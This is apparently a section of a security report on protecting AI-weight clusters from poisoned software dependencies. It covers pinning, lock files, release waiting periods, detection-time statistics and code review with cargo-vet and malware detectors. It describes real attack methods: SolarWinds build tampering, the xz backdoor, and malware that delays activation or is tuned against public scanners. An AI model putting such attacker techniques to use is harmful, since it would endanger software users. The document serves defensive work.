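He et al. tested the common advice to pin direct dependencies. They took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects from GitHub and made a copy of each with every direct dependency pinned to the lowest version its range allowed. They then used an undocumented npm option to choose dependency versions for both the originals and the copies as npm would have done on five dates from September 2022 to September 2023, assuming that nobody updated anything by hand.

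As their measure of exposure to poisoned releases, they counted the dependency rules in each tree that still accepted a range. Pinning reduced the mean number only from 432 to 428, because most of the ranges belonged to transitive dependencies that the project did not control. A regression then related the effect to the number of packages in the tree, n. With F as the number of remaining ranges, the estimated effect of pinning was:

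change in ln(F + 1) = −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n)

Pinning works out to about 28 percent fewer ranges for a tree of 10 packages and 9 percent fewer for 150 packages, but about 6 percent more for 1,000. He and colleagues put the crossover at 498 packages, a size that 26 percent of the GitHub projects reached.

The increase comes from the way npm handles conflicts. When a project and one of its libraries both use package C and both accept a range of versions, npm can install one copy that suits both. If the project pins C to 1.2.0 and the library needs at least 1.3, npm installs two copies. The older copy may bring in dependencies that the newer one no longer needs, and those dependencies can have version ranges of their own.

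The count of ranges is an imperfect measure of risk, because two ranges that accept the same package count twice even though a single poisoned release might satisfy both. He and colleagues also counted the updates that arrived automatically, to measure the risk of an update breaking something. The mean fell from 30 to 25 with pinning, so pinned projects took in somewhat less new code, although the regression explained little of the variation. The study gives good evidence that pinning direct dependencies achieves little in a large npm tree, and weaker evidence that it does harm. Most other package managers, including pip, allow only one version of each package. He and colleagues expect pinning there to reduce risk slightly rather than increase it, but to cause more conflicts that developers must resolve.

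Their alternative is collective pinning, in which the maintainers of a few central packages pin their dependencies and review every update on behalf of everyone else. They simulated attacks on the 1,000 npm packages whose compromise would spread furthest. Without any defence, an attack reached an average of 1.93 percent of npm downloads. When 100 well-chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies, the average reach fell by 30 percent. If those packages could also pass their complete lock files on to their users, it fell by 76 percent, and using only 20 packages cut it by 51 percent. The best choices were heavily downloaded packages that lie on many dependency paths.

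npm does not let packages pass on lock files in this way, so the larger reductions would require a change to npm itself. The simulation also assumes that the chosen maintainers review updates at once and recognise every malicious one. Real reviewers will miss some, so the percentages are upper estimates.

### Locking the whole tree

The 498-package crossover does not apply to a cluster that installs everything from a complete lock file. The study let npm choose versions afresh at each date, as if the projects had no lock file. With a complete lock file, version ranges have no effect during installation, however large the dependency tree. The study recommends complete lock files for applications, and 44 percent of the GitHub projects in its sample already kept a lock file with their source.

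The exposure returns when engineers refresh the lock file. If they regenerate it from scratch, the package manager may replace hundreds of transitive dependencies at once with the newest versions allowed. Lock files are not designed for easy selective updates or audits, as He and colleagues point out. Even so, a developer who refreshes the file once a month has one set of changes to examine, whereas a project without a lock file may receive new code at any installation.

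After pinning, projects in the study had an average of 2.7 dependencies with known vulnerabilities, up from 2.1, even though their transitive dependencies could still receive fixes automatically. A complete lock file blocks those automatic fixes too, so the problem should be worse in a locked cluster.

A lock file also covers only the packages that its package manager installs. A container digest covers everything in the image, including operating system packages and files that scripts downloaded during the build. A developer can therefore build an image once, examine it, and allow the cluster to run only the image with that digest. The accelerator's firmware and the kernel part of its driver are outside the image and need their own digests. All these digests could go into the list of authorised programs that the draft SL5 standard requires for weight enclaves.

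### How common strict pins are

Few organisations pin their build tools strictly. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) found that only 4 percent of organisations using GitHub's build service pinned every publicly listed tool by hash, and 71 percent pinned none. Two percent still ran a tool that attackers had previously compromised and did not pin it by hash. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 6.3 percent of 382 sampled build workflows pinned at least one tool by commit hash. The share was 2.7 percent among workflows for Python, the main language of AI development.

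Datadog found that 32 percent of organisations had used a public Docker image within a day of its creation, which suggests that many take new images with little delay. It did not count how many pin container images by digest.

Converting to hashes takes a moderate amount of work. In *Speedrunrunning SHA pinning for GitHub Actions org-wide* (2026), an engineer at the security company Semgrep describes enforcing hash pinning across some 350 repositories with about 80 sets of changes over a couple of days. GitHub (2025) had made this enforcement possible the previous August by adding a setting that fails any workflow that uses a tool without a full commit hash.

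GitHub has also made it harder to change published files. Since June 2025 it has displayed a SHA-256 digest for each file uploaded to a release (*Releases now expose digests for release assets*, 2025). In October it made immutable releases generally available. According to GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025), nobody can alter the files of such a release or move its tag, even if the project later switches the feature off. GitHub's documentation adds that an attacker cannot delete the repository and reuse the tag in a new one with the same name.

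Maintainers must turn on immutable releases, and their older releases stay changeable unless they republish them. The feature would have blocked the method used in the tj-actions attack for any release it covered. It would not have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM, in which the attacker published a new version, so customers still need their own pins.

Pinning a build tool by hash does not pin the other tools it may call by mutable tag, and neither measure closes this gap. In March, GitHub (2026) announced a lock section for build workflows that would record the commit hash of every tool, including nested ones, and prevent the run from starting if a hash does not match. Classmethod's *Securely Pinning Action Versions in GitHub Actions* gave September 2026 as the planned release date. Also in March, GitHub (2026) added immutable releases for developers who run GitHub on their own servers,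 as an isolated organisation might, but without the signed attestations that let customers verify a release elsewhere.

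## How long poisoned releases stay undetected and how long to wait

Pinning sets which version a cluster installs, but engineers still have to decide when to move to a newer one. Part of that decision can be handled by a waiting period, which blocks each release until it reaches a set age. How much protection this gives depends on how quickly other people find malicious code in new releases.

### The share of attacks that waiting stops

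Time to detection is the time from the publication of a poisoned release to its public discovery or removal. Let S(d) be the share of poisoned releases that are still undetected d days after publication. S(0) is 1, because nobody has detected anything at the moment of publication, and S falls as discoveries come in. A customer who waits d days never installs the releases that people find within those d days, so the waiting period stops a share equal to

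1 − S(d)

For example, if 12 of every 100 poisoned releases are still undetected after one day, S(1) is 0.12 and a one-day wait stops 88 percent of them.

The formula works only if customers can no longer get a malicious file once it is detected. The registry usually removes the file, but copies can survive elsewhere. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages on the major PyPI mirrors. A customer who installs from a mirror therefore has to check its contents against current malware reports when the wait ends.

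The waiting period also has to start when the file becomes publicly available. Dependabot measures the age of a GitHub build tool from the date of the tagged commit, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait. On PyPI, attackers could add a new file to a version old enough to pass everyone's waiting period. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that PyPI closed most of this gap in July 2026 by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old.

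The expression 1 − S(d) describes a customer who would otherwise install every release immediately, as many automated builds do. A weight-holding cluster may instead take new versions in batches. Suppose its engineers refresh the lock file every R days and take the newest version that has passed the d-day wait. Their chance of installing a given poisoned release is then the average value of S between day d and day d + R, provided that no newer version replaces it first.

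If engineers refresh the cluster monthly with no waiting period, a poisoned release that stays online for three hours has about a 1 in 240 chance of being available when they download updates. They are certain to install one that stays online for nine months, even with a seven-day wait. A monthly schedule therefore already avoids most short-lived releases, and much of the remaining risk comes from long-lived ones. Waiting helps the developer's build machines far more, because they fetch packages all day.

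### Measurements of time to detection

The most detailed timings cover attacks with stolen credentials. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 of these attacks, from 2018 to 2026, in which someone used a maintainer's account or publishing token to release malicious versions of an existing package. Ten were on npm and two on PyPI, and together they produced 41 malicious releases of 15 packages. Registries no longer serve these files, so the removal times come from security advisories and maintainers' descriptions of the attacks.

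The median poisoned release stayed online for 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown. None of the others stayed online for more than 2.5 days, so in this sample a three-day wait would have worked as well as a seven-day wait.

Of the 40 known removal times, 17 are exact, 20 are upper bounds and 3 are inferences, so some releases may have disappeared sooner than recorded. The small sample is a bigger weakness. Releases from one attack tend to appear and disappear together, so the number of attacks is a better measure of the sample's size than the number of releases. A seven-day wait kept out every release in 11 of the 12 attacks. Even if these 12 were a random sample of all such attacks, an exact 95 percent confidence interval for the share of attacks stopped by that wait would extend down to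 about 62 percent.

Santos-Grueiro also took a census of npm malware advisories in GitHub's database from April 2023 to September 2026. It covers only packages that already had at least three clean versions, which excludes most packages created purely to spread malware. Of 4,229 malicious versions, 76 percent had an advisory within one day of publication, 83 percent within seven days and 90 percent within thirty. That puts S(7) at 0.17, compared with 0.02 in the reconstructed attacks. The census figure is probably too high, because GitHub often publishes an advisory after npm has removed the file. The census also depends heavily on a few large campaigns, since its 1,654 packages come from only 33 incidents.

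Older figures look much worse. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) examined 174 malicious packages from 2015 to 2019 and found that they had been available for an average of 209 days before anyone reported them publicly. Registries have improved since then, but comparing that average with the 3.1-hour median exaggerates the improvement. A few packages that go unreported for a very long time can raise an average without affecting a median, and many packages in the older collection were obscure lookalikes with few users to notice a problem.

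Two informal lists have influenced practice more than either study. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, by William Woodruff (posting as yossarian), examines ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week. A seven-day wait would have stopped those eight, and a fourteen-day wait would have stopped nine. The tenth was the backdoor in the compression library xz, which took about five weeks to be discovered.

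GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* relies on a review of 21 widely reported incidents, which appears to be the one in *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*. According to that article's table, a seven-day wait would have stopped 11 of the incidents and limited the damage in 2 more. The other 8 include Log4Shell, which was an accidental flaw rather than an attack, and four attacks that did not go through a package registry. Excluding those five, a seven-day wait would have stopped 11 of the remaining 16 incidents.

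Both lists include the tj-actions attack among those that waiting stops, although it moved the tags of old versions. Waiting helps against such an attack only if the project pins a commit hash and delays accepting a new one.

| Sample | Stopped by 1 day | Stopped by 7 days | Stopped by a longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 releases from 12 attacks with stolen credentials | 88% | 98% | 98% at 30 days |
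| 4,229 malicious npm versions with advisories | 76% | 83% | 90% at 30 days |
| Ten well-known attacks | not given | 80% | 90% at 14 days |
| 21 widely reported incidents | not given | 52% | not given |

A poisoned release stays up until someone suspects it and the registry responds. In the March attack on LiteLLM, it took 1 hour 19 minutes for anyone to suspect the release and another 1 hour 12 minutes for the registry to respond (PyPI, 2026). Reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine of Telnyx, another package in the same campaign, without waiting for staff. PyPI handled 66 percent of its 2025 malware reports within four hours and 92 percent within 24 (PyPI, 2025). These times exclude how long the malware was up before it was reported. The remaining 8 percent of reports took more than a day to handle, which is a reason to wait longer than one day before installing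 a release.

### Refusing releases with weaker provenance

Santos-Grueiro mainly studied a control that does not depend on time, the optional "no-downgrade" policy in pnpm, a JavaScript package manager. The policy rejects a release if an earlier release of the same package carried stronger evidence of its origin. It ranks publication through a build workflow registered with npm highest, then a provenance attestation, then no evidence. An attacker who uploads a file by hand with a stolen token skips the project's usual workflow, so the malicious release may lack evidence that earlier ones had.

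The policy flagged 17 of the 41 releases when replayed on them, all from the five attacks on packages that had published evidence before. Santos-Grueiro concluded from each attacker's access that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the policy by adding evidence. For 13 of those, the package's history contained only provenance attestations. The policy checks that an attestation exists but not which repository it names, so an attacker could have attached one from their own repository. The other two were the axios releases, whose attacker controlled the maintainer's account and could have registered a different workflow there.

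The policy flagged all five releases that a one-day wait would have missed, so the two controls together would have stopped all 41. But these attackers had little reason to forge evidence, because few customers were checking it. If the policy became common, attackers would have a reason to forge evidence, and doing so would take little effort.

In the census, only 17.5 percent of attacked packages had any earlier evidence to compare with, and the policy would have flagged at most 12 percent of the malicious versions. Advisories for the flagged versions were unusually slow to appear, and fewer than half had one after seven days. This suggests that the policy can catch some releases that waiting would miss, although two campaigns account for about 70 percent of the flagged versions. Another 119 malicious versions were published through their projects' own registered workflows, and the policy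 would have accepted all of them.

The policy also blocks legitimate software, including the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. It blocked 14 of those because a maintainer had published a single security fix by hand. A developer can use the policy to prompt a human review, but it does not justify a shorter wait.

### SolarWinds and other slow attacks

SolarWinds, an American company, sells Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. In 2020 thousands of companies and many US government agencies used it, often giving it high privileges because it had to log in to the equipment it monitored. The US government attributed the attack on Orion to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

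The attackers had entered SolarWinds' network by September 2019. That autumn they added harmless code to an Orion release, apparently to test whether they could alter the product unnoticed. In February 2020 they installed a program on the build machines that detected when an Orion build began, replaced one source file with a malicious version during compilation, and then restored the original. Developers who read the source saw nothing unusual, and SolarWinds signed the malicious build with its genuine certificate.

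From 26 March 2020, customers could download the first release with the working backdoor. The backdoor stayed idle for up to two weeks after installation, so a customer could not use up this delay by waiting before installing. The backdoor then inspected the machine and stopped if it found certain security or analysis tools, or a network name that suggested a test environment or SolarWinds itself.

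If the machine passed, the backdoor sent a DNS query containing an encoded form of the organisation's internal network name. The attackers could see from these queries who had installed Orion and decide whom to pursue. They could order the backdoor to shut down permanently at organisations that did not interest them. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed a poisoned release. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the attackers went on to compromise, so the owners of over 99 percent of the installations had little to notice.

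The attackers removed their program from the build machines in June. In December FireEye, a security company that was itself among the victims, traced a break-in on its own network to Orion. It published its findings on 13 December, 262 days after the first release with the backdoor. A customer who had waited six months would still have installed that release.

In two other cases, attackers also targeted only a few of the computers they could reach. In 2017, attackers inserted a backdoor into CCleaner, a Windows cleanup program, and about 2.27 million people installed the poisoned version over roughly four weeks. The attackers sent further malware to only about 40 machines, at technology and telecommunications companies. In 2023, North Korean attackers poisoned 3CX's desktop phone program. Their code waited at least a week before contacting them, and the attack lasted for weeks. Researchers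 found the most capable backdoor on only a handful of computers, and the known victims included cryptocurrency companies.

More recent vendor attacks follow this pattern. Vanderlee and Carrera, who work on threat intelligence at Google, describe such attacks as rare and mostly espionage that deliberately targets few victims. Attackers controlled the update server of the text editor Notepad++ from June to December 2025. In early 2026 another group poisoned installers of DAEMON Tools, a Windows program for reading disc images. The group used the installers to profile victims and sent its advanced malware only to those of strategic interest.

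Malicious packages on public registries can also go undetected for years. *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and remained on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

### Why the measurements overstate the benefit

S(d) should cover every poisoned release, but researchers can time only the ones that somebody has found. Suppose a share u of all poisoned releases remains undiscovered when a study ends, and let S*(d) be the curve for the discovered ones. Then

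S(d) = u + (1 − u) × S*(d)

If S*(7) is 0.02, as in the reconstructed attacks, and u is 0.2, then S(7) is about 0.22. A seven-day wait would then stop 78 percent of poisoned releases rather than 98 percent. Nobody knows u, but it is likely to be highest for recent attacks, because a 2026 backdoor that takes two years to find cannot appear in a 2026 study.

Most of the attacks discovered so far were noisy. In September 2025 an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving up credentials and poisoned chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. According to GitHub, the malicious code rewrote cryptocurrency addresses in any browser application that loaded it, and npm removed the packages after about two hours. Quick discovery is acceptable to a thief who wants to collect as much as possible before inevitably being noticed. An attacker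 trying to steal model weights, however, may need only one victim and benefits from months of preparation.

Santos-Grueiro's main sample also leaves out attackers who control a project's build service. It includes the two Ultralytics releases that the attacker uploaded with a stolen token, but not the earlier two, which the project's own workflow published. The SolarWinds attackers controlled a build service, so the 3.1-hour median gives little indication of how long the attackers who matter most to a weight-holding cluster would go undetected. Controlling a build service doesn't always delay detection, since the October attack on LiteLLM was discovered quickly.

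Attackers can also change their methods in response to waiting periods. The measured curve comes from years in which most targets updated quickly, so few attackers had a reason to wait. Malicious code can check the date and do nothing for its first month, or look for signs of a particular company before it acts. These tactics mainly defeat detection by symptoms, such as crashes, overloaded processors and unexpected network traffic. Someone who reads or scans the file may still find the code, and a long delay gives them more time to do so.

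### If everyone waits

Another objection is that waiting works only while other people do not wait. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that customers who wait rely on everyone else as unpaid testers, who install the malware, suffer the damage and raise the alarm. As more customers wait, fewer testers remain. The usual reply is that automated scanners and security researchers examine new releases without needing a victim first.

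Both sides agree that somebody must examine the release during the wait, so the question is how many discoveries depend on ordinary users. If one customer waits d days while others install at once, it avoids every poisoned release that scanners or users expose by day d. If all customers wait d days, no user encounters the release before then, so they avoid only the poisoned releases that scanners, researchers and maintainers find. The protection lost equals the share of poisoned releases that only users would have caught in time.

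The security company Socket flagged the axios attack within about six minutes of publication, but the March version of the LiteLLM malware and the Ultralytics miner were discovered because they caused trouble on users' own machines. No study in this area has measured, across a large sample, how often poisoned releases are found in each of these ways.

Trials show that scanners can be useful at the scale of a registry. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found an average of 2.48 malicious ones a day. It raised about two false alarms a day, few enough for PyPI's small staff to check by hand. To keep false alarms that low, its developers set it to flag at most one harmless package in a thousand, which generally means missing more malware than a looser setting would.

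A company can use a more sensitive setting because it has fewer packages to examine. In a second trial, the same scanner monitored 1,596 packages in use at a large software company. The scanner's developers raised the allowed false-alarm rate to 10 percent, but it produced only 1.24 false alarms a day, which would take a few minutes to review. An AI developer could use its waiting period to run its own sensitive scanner on the releases it intends to install.

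Scanners struggle to tell malicious packages from harmless ones because both open network connections and start other programs. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) describes this problem as the gap between capability and intent. The study also examines why machine-learning detectors become less accurate over time. Other scanners depend on hand-written rules, and Schneider notes that they catch malware only if somebody has written a rule for the signs that a particular attacker leaves. A well-funded attacker can run the public scanners on a poisoned release before publishing it and revise the code until none of them flags it.

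*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes that registries hold every new release in an upload queue before anyone can install it. The Linux distribution Debian similarly waits 2 to 10 days before moving a package from its unstable collection to its testing one. A queue would protect people who have never heard of waiting periods. It would also alert maintainers to releases they had not authorised, which could expose many attacks that use stolen credentials, even without a scanner. However, no users except volunteers would run the software during the queue, so detection would depend on scanners, researchers and maintainers, just as it would if every customer waited.

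For now, plenty of users install new releases early, as the many unpinned installations of LiteLLM in March showed. The free-rider objection is therefore a weak reason for any one developer not to wait today, though it is a sound warning about the future. A developer can also reduce its dependence on others by waiting longer than they do. If most users wait three days, a developer that waits fourteen still benefits from eleven days of their experience.

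### Waiting periods in practice

Package managers and update services have quickly adopted waiting periods. Willison (2026) quotes GitHub's announcement of 14 July that Dependabot would wait at least three days before proposing a new version. Security updates skip the wait. GitHub chose three days to outlast the period in which most attacks on popular packages are discovered, without delaying updates more than necessary. It warns that the wait does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems.

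pnpm has had a one-day default since version 11, but in a weak form. If no sufficiently old version meets a project's requirements, pnpm installs a younger one. Since version 11.1.3 it has refused to do so if the user sets the waiting period explicitly, even if the chosen value is also one day. An AI developer that uses pnpm should therefore write the setting down instead of relying on the default.

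The Python installers pip, uv and Poetry all offer a waiting period, but users have to switch it on. Conda, a package manager popular in scientific computing, had only an open proposal for one by late 2026. Chip makers' drivers and firmware do not pass through these tools, so the developer has to record when each file became available and enforce the wait itself.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) tracked the settings of 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot from July 2025 to April 2026, before Dependabot's default changed. Only 135, or 9 percent, adopted a waiting period. None had abandoned it by the end of the study, and the few temporary removals came from technical problems, such as Dependabot failing to run.

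Of the 244 general delays that Tanaka and colleagues found, 157 were exactly seven days, and the others ranged from 2 to 42 days. A repository can have separate delays for its Python packages, its container images and so on. Maintainers later raised a general delay six times, each time from three or four days to seven, and never lowered one.

This agreement is weak evidence that seven days is the right length. Of the 92 adoptions with a known motive, 43 followed a warning from a security checker such as zizmor, which by default flags any Dependabot waiting period shorter than seven days. Many maintainers may have chosen seven days just to clear the warning. Tanaka and colleagues describe seven days as a reference point, not an optimum.

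A waiting period set in Dependabot also covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes. An engineer who installs a package by hand on a laptop can still receive a version published ten minutes earlier. OpenAI's incomplete rollout left a similar gap at the time of the TanStack attack. A developer can close this gap by letting machines install only from an internal repository that enforces the wait on every install.

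### A defensible delay

Most of the protection against criminals comes from the first day of waiting, which stopped 88 percent of the reconstructed releases and 76 percent of the versions in the census. Three days would have outlasted every reconstructed attack whose lifetime is known, but a weekend or a slow registry response could use up much of that time. Dependabot's new default will also make many early installers wait longer, which could delay detection. Waiting seven days allows for these delays with little added downside.

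For a cluster that holds model weights, seven days is a reasonable minimum wait for routine updates, and 14 to 30 days is easy to justify if nobody needs the new version sooner. In the census, extending the wait from 7 to 30 days caught only another 7 of every 100 malicious versions, and even that gain may reflect advisories published late more than malware discovered late. Urgent security fixes need separate treatment, since an attacker can exploit the unpatched flaw during the wait.

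No practical waiting period is a dependable defence against a state attacker. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that waiting can provide more time but does not make a release trustworthy. Sonatype sells a competing product, but the SolarWinds case supports the point. Waiting nine months would have kept out the first poisoned Orion release, but it would also have left every customer nine months behind on ordinary fixes. A developer that plans for a state attacker should assume that S(d) stays close to 1 for any delay it could tolerate, and choose its other controls as if the poisoned release will still be undetected when the wait ends.

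## Reviewing dependency changes before they enter a build

A developer that expects a poisoned release to go undetected through any waiting period has to look for the malicious code. Reviewers usually compare the new release with the last one they approved and read only the lines that changed. They also need to compare the published package with its source repository, because maintainers and outside experts mostly look at the repository, while customers install the package.

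### Comparing a package with its repository

The Ultralytics miner and the malware in both LiteLLM attacks were in the published packages but not in the projects' repositories, so comparing the packages with the repositories would have exposed all three.

The comparison is harder when the attacker is a maintainer. In early 2024 a maintainer of xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, released two versions with a backdoor. Freund traced it after noticing slow remote logins on a test system, and reported it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). Most of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as test files. The build instruction that activated it was only in the release archives, the packed copies of the source that Linux distributors build from. According to *The xz attack shell script* (2024), the backdoor let anyone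 with the right certificate run code through the remote login service.

A reviewer who compared the archive with the repository would have found an extra build file, but such archives normally contain build files that the repository lacks. Bachmeyer (2024) pointed out that the backdoor would have passed a proposed rule allowing archives to add files but not change existing ones. The attacker had altered a standard file and given it a higher version number and a current copyright year. To catch this, a reviewer would have had to compare the file with the GNU project's published original.

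Packages also often differ from their source repositories for harmless reasons. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) examined up to ten recent updates of each of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in four registries. Its tool finds the repository commit tagged with the release's version number, then lists files and changed lines that are in the package but not in the repository. On PyPI, 34 percent of updates had at least one such file and 8 percent had such lines. Machine-generated C and C++ header files made up 46 percent of the extra files. Compiled programs, which reviewers would have to rebuild from source, made up another 7 percent.

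An alarm for every difference would therefore go off for more than a third of PyPI updates. An alarm makes more sense when a package that never had extra files gains some. Some of these alarms would still be false, since about half of the packages with extra files had them in only some updates. The tool also failed on 30 percent of the PyPI updates. Across the four registries, the usual reason for failure was that maintainers had not tagged the commit they released.

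### How cargo-vet blocks unreviewed code

Mozilla developed cargo-vet for projects written in the programming language Rust. It records who has reviewed each outside package, or crate, and blocks unreviewed ones. Mozilla's *Cargo Vet* counts 406 outside crates in Firefox, 107 of which are also in each of two other large Rust projects, so sharing reviews can save a lot of repeated work.

Setting up cargo-vet takes about five minutes because it starts by exempting every existing crate. From then on, the build service checks each proposed change and rejects any that brings in unreviewed code. In Mozilla's example, a developer updates three crates and the check fails. cargo-vet then works out the smallest review needed for each crate to pass: 10 changed lines for one, 253 for another, and all 2,033 lines of a third, which nobody has reviewed.

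Before reading any code, the developer can look for reviews by other organisations. Cargo-vet searches a list of published audit files, and the developer can import one and so accept that organisation's reviews. In another of Mozilla's examples, an import cuts the code to review from 2,033 lines to 17 because the other organisation has already reviewed a similar version. An import covers only the organisation's own audits, not those it has imported from others.

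A reviewer then reads the remaining code and records the result in a file stored with the project.

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Full audit | Someone reviewed all of one version |
| Delta audit | Someone reviewed the changes between two versions |
| Violation | The listed versions fail the criteria, even if they have an exemption |
| Wildcard audit | Every version that a named account publishes before an end date counts as reviewed |
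| Exemption | The project uses this version without a review |

Reviewers can approve version 1.2.4 by combining a full audit of version 1.2.3 with a delta audit, which covers only the changes from 1.2.3 to 1.2.4. They also record the criteria for each audit. "Safe-to-run" means that the crate does nothing surprising on a workstation, such as reading unrelated files or contacting untrusted addresses. "Safe-to-deploy" also means that the crate will not introduce a serious vulnerability into production software that handles untrusted input. Reviewers do not have to check all of the crate's logic for this, but they do have to understand its use of powerful functions, such as file access, and its "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer takes over some of the memory checks that Rust normally performs.

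The system depends on honest and careful reviewers. Mozilla concedes that there is no real way to check an auditor's work, and recommends that larger projects put a small group in charge of approving audits. Some reviews are also partial for good reason. According to Mozilla's records for Firefox, the reviewer of an update to a graphics crate read all the hand-written code and the changes to the program that generates the rest, but only some of the generated code.

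Wildcard audits are a bigger concern for a weight-holding cluster. Firefox has dozens of them, mainly for crates that Mozilla's own staff write or review. If an attacker steals an approved account, cargo-vet accepts the attacker's release without anyone reading it. An AI developer that builds a similar check for Python packages should leave out wildcard audits and tie each audit to the file's digest as well as its version number.

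### Other ways to organise review

cargo-crev, an earlier tool that partly inspired cargo-vet, relies on individuals instead of organisations. Reviewers sign their reviews cryptographically and publish them in their own repositories. A user names some trusted reviewers, and the tool also counts the people those reviewers trust, and so on. This makes more reviews available, but an attacker needs to win over only one person in the network. The xz attacker gained a maintainer's position, so patient deception of this kind is a realistic threat. Cargo-vet's direct imports are easier to control.

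Large companies can make review part of their internal development process. Google copies the open-source code used in its main internal codebase into one directory, so it can easily find every project that uses a given package. Its security review runs in parallel with other work and typically does not delay a launch. In a cluster that holds model weights, however, the review must be complete before anything runs.

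The *unsafe Rust Guidelines* for Chromium, Google's browser project, require cargo-vet audits for outside Rust crates, and an automated check enforces this before engineers can submit a change. But Chromium calls it unrealistic to re-audit every unsafe block at each update, and for updates to exempted crates, reviewers skim the changes and use their judgement. They can also skip tests, benchmarks and examples, but the xz attacker hid the backdoor in test files. A team that skips these files should delete them before building, which would have disabled the xz backdoor.

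### How much work review takes

Maintainers have already reviewed some of the code in dependency updates. In data from 2021, Imtiaz and Williams found evidence that a second person had reviewed 53 percent of the changed lines in the median PyPI update. Twenty-four percent of PyPI updates had full review coverage and 30 percent had none. The npm median was only 6 percent, though the tool could not trace much of the generated JavaScript. These figures may overstate review because the study counted a change as reviewed if someone other than its author merged it, whether or not that person read it.

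A customer that wants its own review has to pay for it. The median PyPI update changed 77 lines, but the total depends on how many packages the cluster uses. A Python environment for AI work can easily contain 100 or more, since PyTorch alone has typically brought in about two dozen on machines with NVIDIA accelerators. The monthly workload for one container image is

hours = reviewers × updates × (lines per update ÷ lines read per hour + fixed hours per update)

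The estimate below rests on these assumptions, which are illustrative rather than measured:

- The image contains 200 outside Python packages.
- Engineers refresh it monthly, and 30 percent of the packages have a new version each time, which makes 60 updates.
- Two people independently read every changed line, at 300 lines an hour.
- Each reviewer spends another 10 minutes per update on comparing the package with its repository and recording the result.
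- A full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month.

| Average lines changed per update | Reviewer hours per month | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | 51 | 0.3 |
| 500 | 220 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 820 | 5.1 |

The top row is almost certainly too low because it uses the measured median in place of the average, and a few large releases can make up most of the total. In Mozilla's three-crate example, the median review is 253 lines but the average is 765. A monthly refresh may also combine several releases of the same package. One to five full-time reviewers is therefore more realistic under these assumptions, and a well-funded AI developer could afford that.

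The estimate leaves out the operating system, drivers, compiled files and the first review of the existing code. If the 200 packages averaged 10,000 lines each, that first review would take two reviewers about 13,300 hours in total, or almost seven years of full-time work for one person. This is why cargo-vet starts by exempting existing packages. The simplest way to reduce the work is to remove packages the cluster does not need, which also ends their monthly reviews.

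### How well malware detectors perform

Automated detectors can help reviewers decide which packages to check first. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* tests 11 tools, most of them on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. Precision is the share of flagged packages that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious packages that a tool flags.

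| Detector | What it looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | Any use of sensitive functions | 50.4% | 98.7% |
| GENIE | Strict evidence of data theft | 99.8% | 46.1% |
| GuardDog | Suspicious installation scripts, links and data flows | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| SocketAI, rebuilt from its published description | A language model's judgement of the code alone | 98.2% | 44.4% |
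| IntelGuard | A language model's comparison with known malware | 98.2% | 93.8% |
| IntelGuard or MalPacDetector | A warning from either tool | 96.8% | 97.2% |

These precision figures would not hold in daily use, because almost half the packages in the test were malicious. IntelGuard wrongly flagged 108 of the harmless packages, or 1.5 percent. If one in 10,000 real updates were malicious, IntelGuard would raise about 158 false alarms for every malicious update it caught, and its precision would be below 1 percent. That is still manageable for a single cluster, since 60 updates a month would produce about one false alarm.

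Recall matters more for the cluster, and detectors tend to miss certain kinds of malware. In 21 percent of the malicious versions, the attack was a command in the package's installation settings, with no malicious JavaScript for a code scanner to find. GuardDog caught only 7 percent of packages that assembled and ran new code at runtime. Password theft is hard to recognise because legitimate login libraries use the same functions. Detectors also did poorly against malware that checks its surroundings before acting, as the SolarWinds backdoor did. The study gives two different averages for this group, 39.5 and 51.7 percent.

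The overall scores probably overstate how well these tools would work against a state attacker. Eighty percent of the malicious versions used no evasion technique. IntelGuard also draws on more than 8,000 reports about past threats, and if some of them describe malware in the test, its recall for new attacks will be lower.

### Language models as reviewers

SocketAI and IntelGuard both used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, but their recall differed by 49 percentage points. SocketAI skipped files beyond the first 20 and told the model to challenge its own suspicions, which often led it to drop correct answers. IntelGuard gave the model similar code from known attacks. How a developer sets up the review can therefore matter a great deal, and results from this model are weak evidence of the limits of the far stronger ones available in late 2026.

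Newer agents can find subtle flaws in widely used code. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) reports 22 agent audits of 19 crates, including ones for compression and cryptography. The audits confirmed 269 distinct problems, 213 of which were cases of undefined behaviour, where a program breaks the language's rules and may corrupt memory. Memory checkers and similar tools helped confirm the findings, so they did not rest on a model's opinion alone. These were all ordinary flaws, so the results do not show that an agent would recognise a hidden backdoor.

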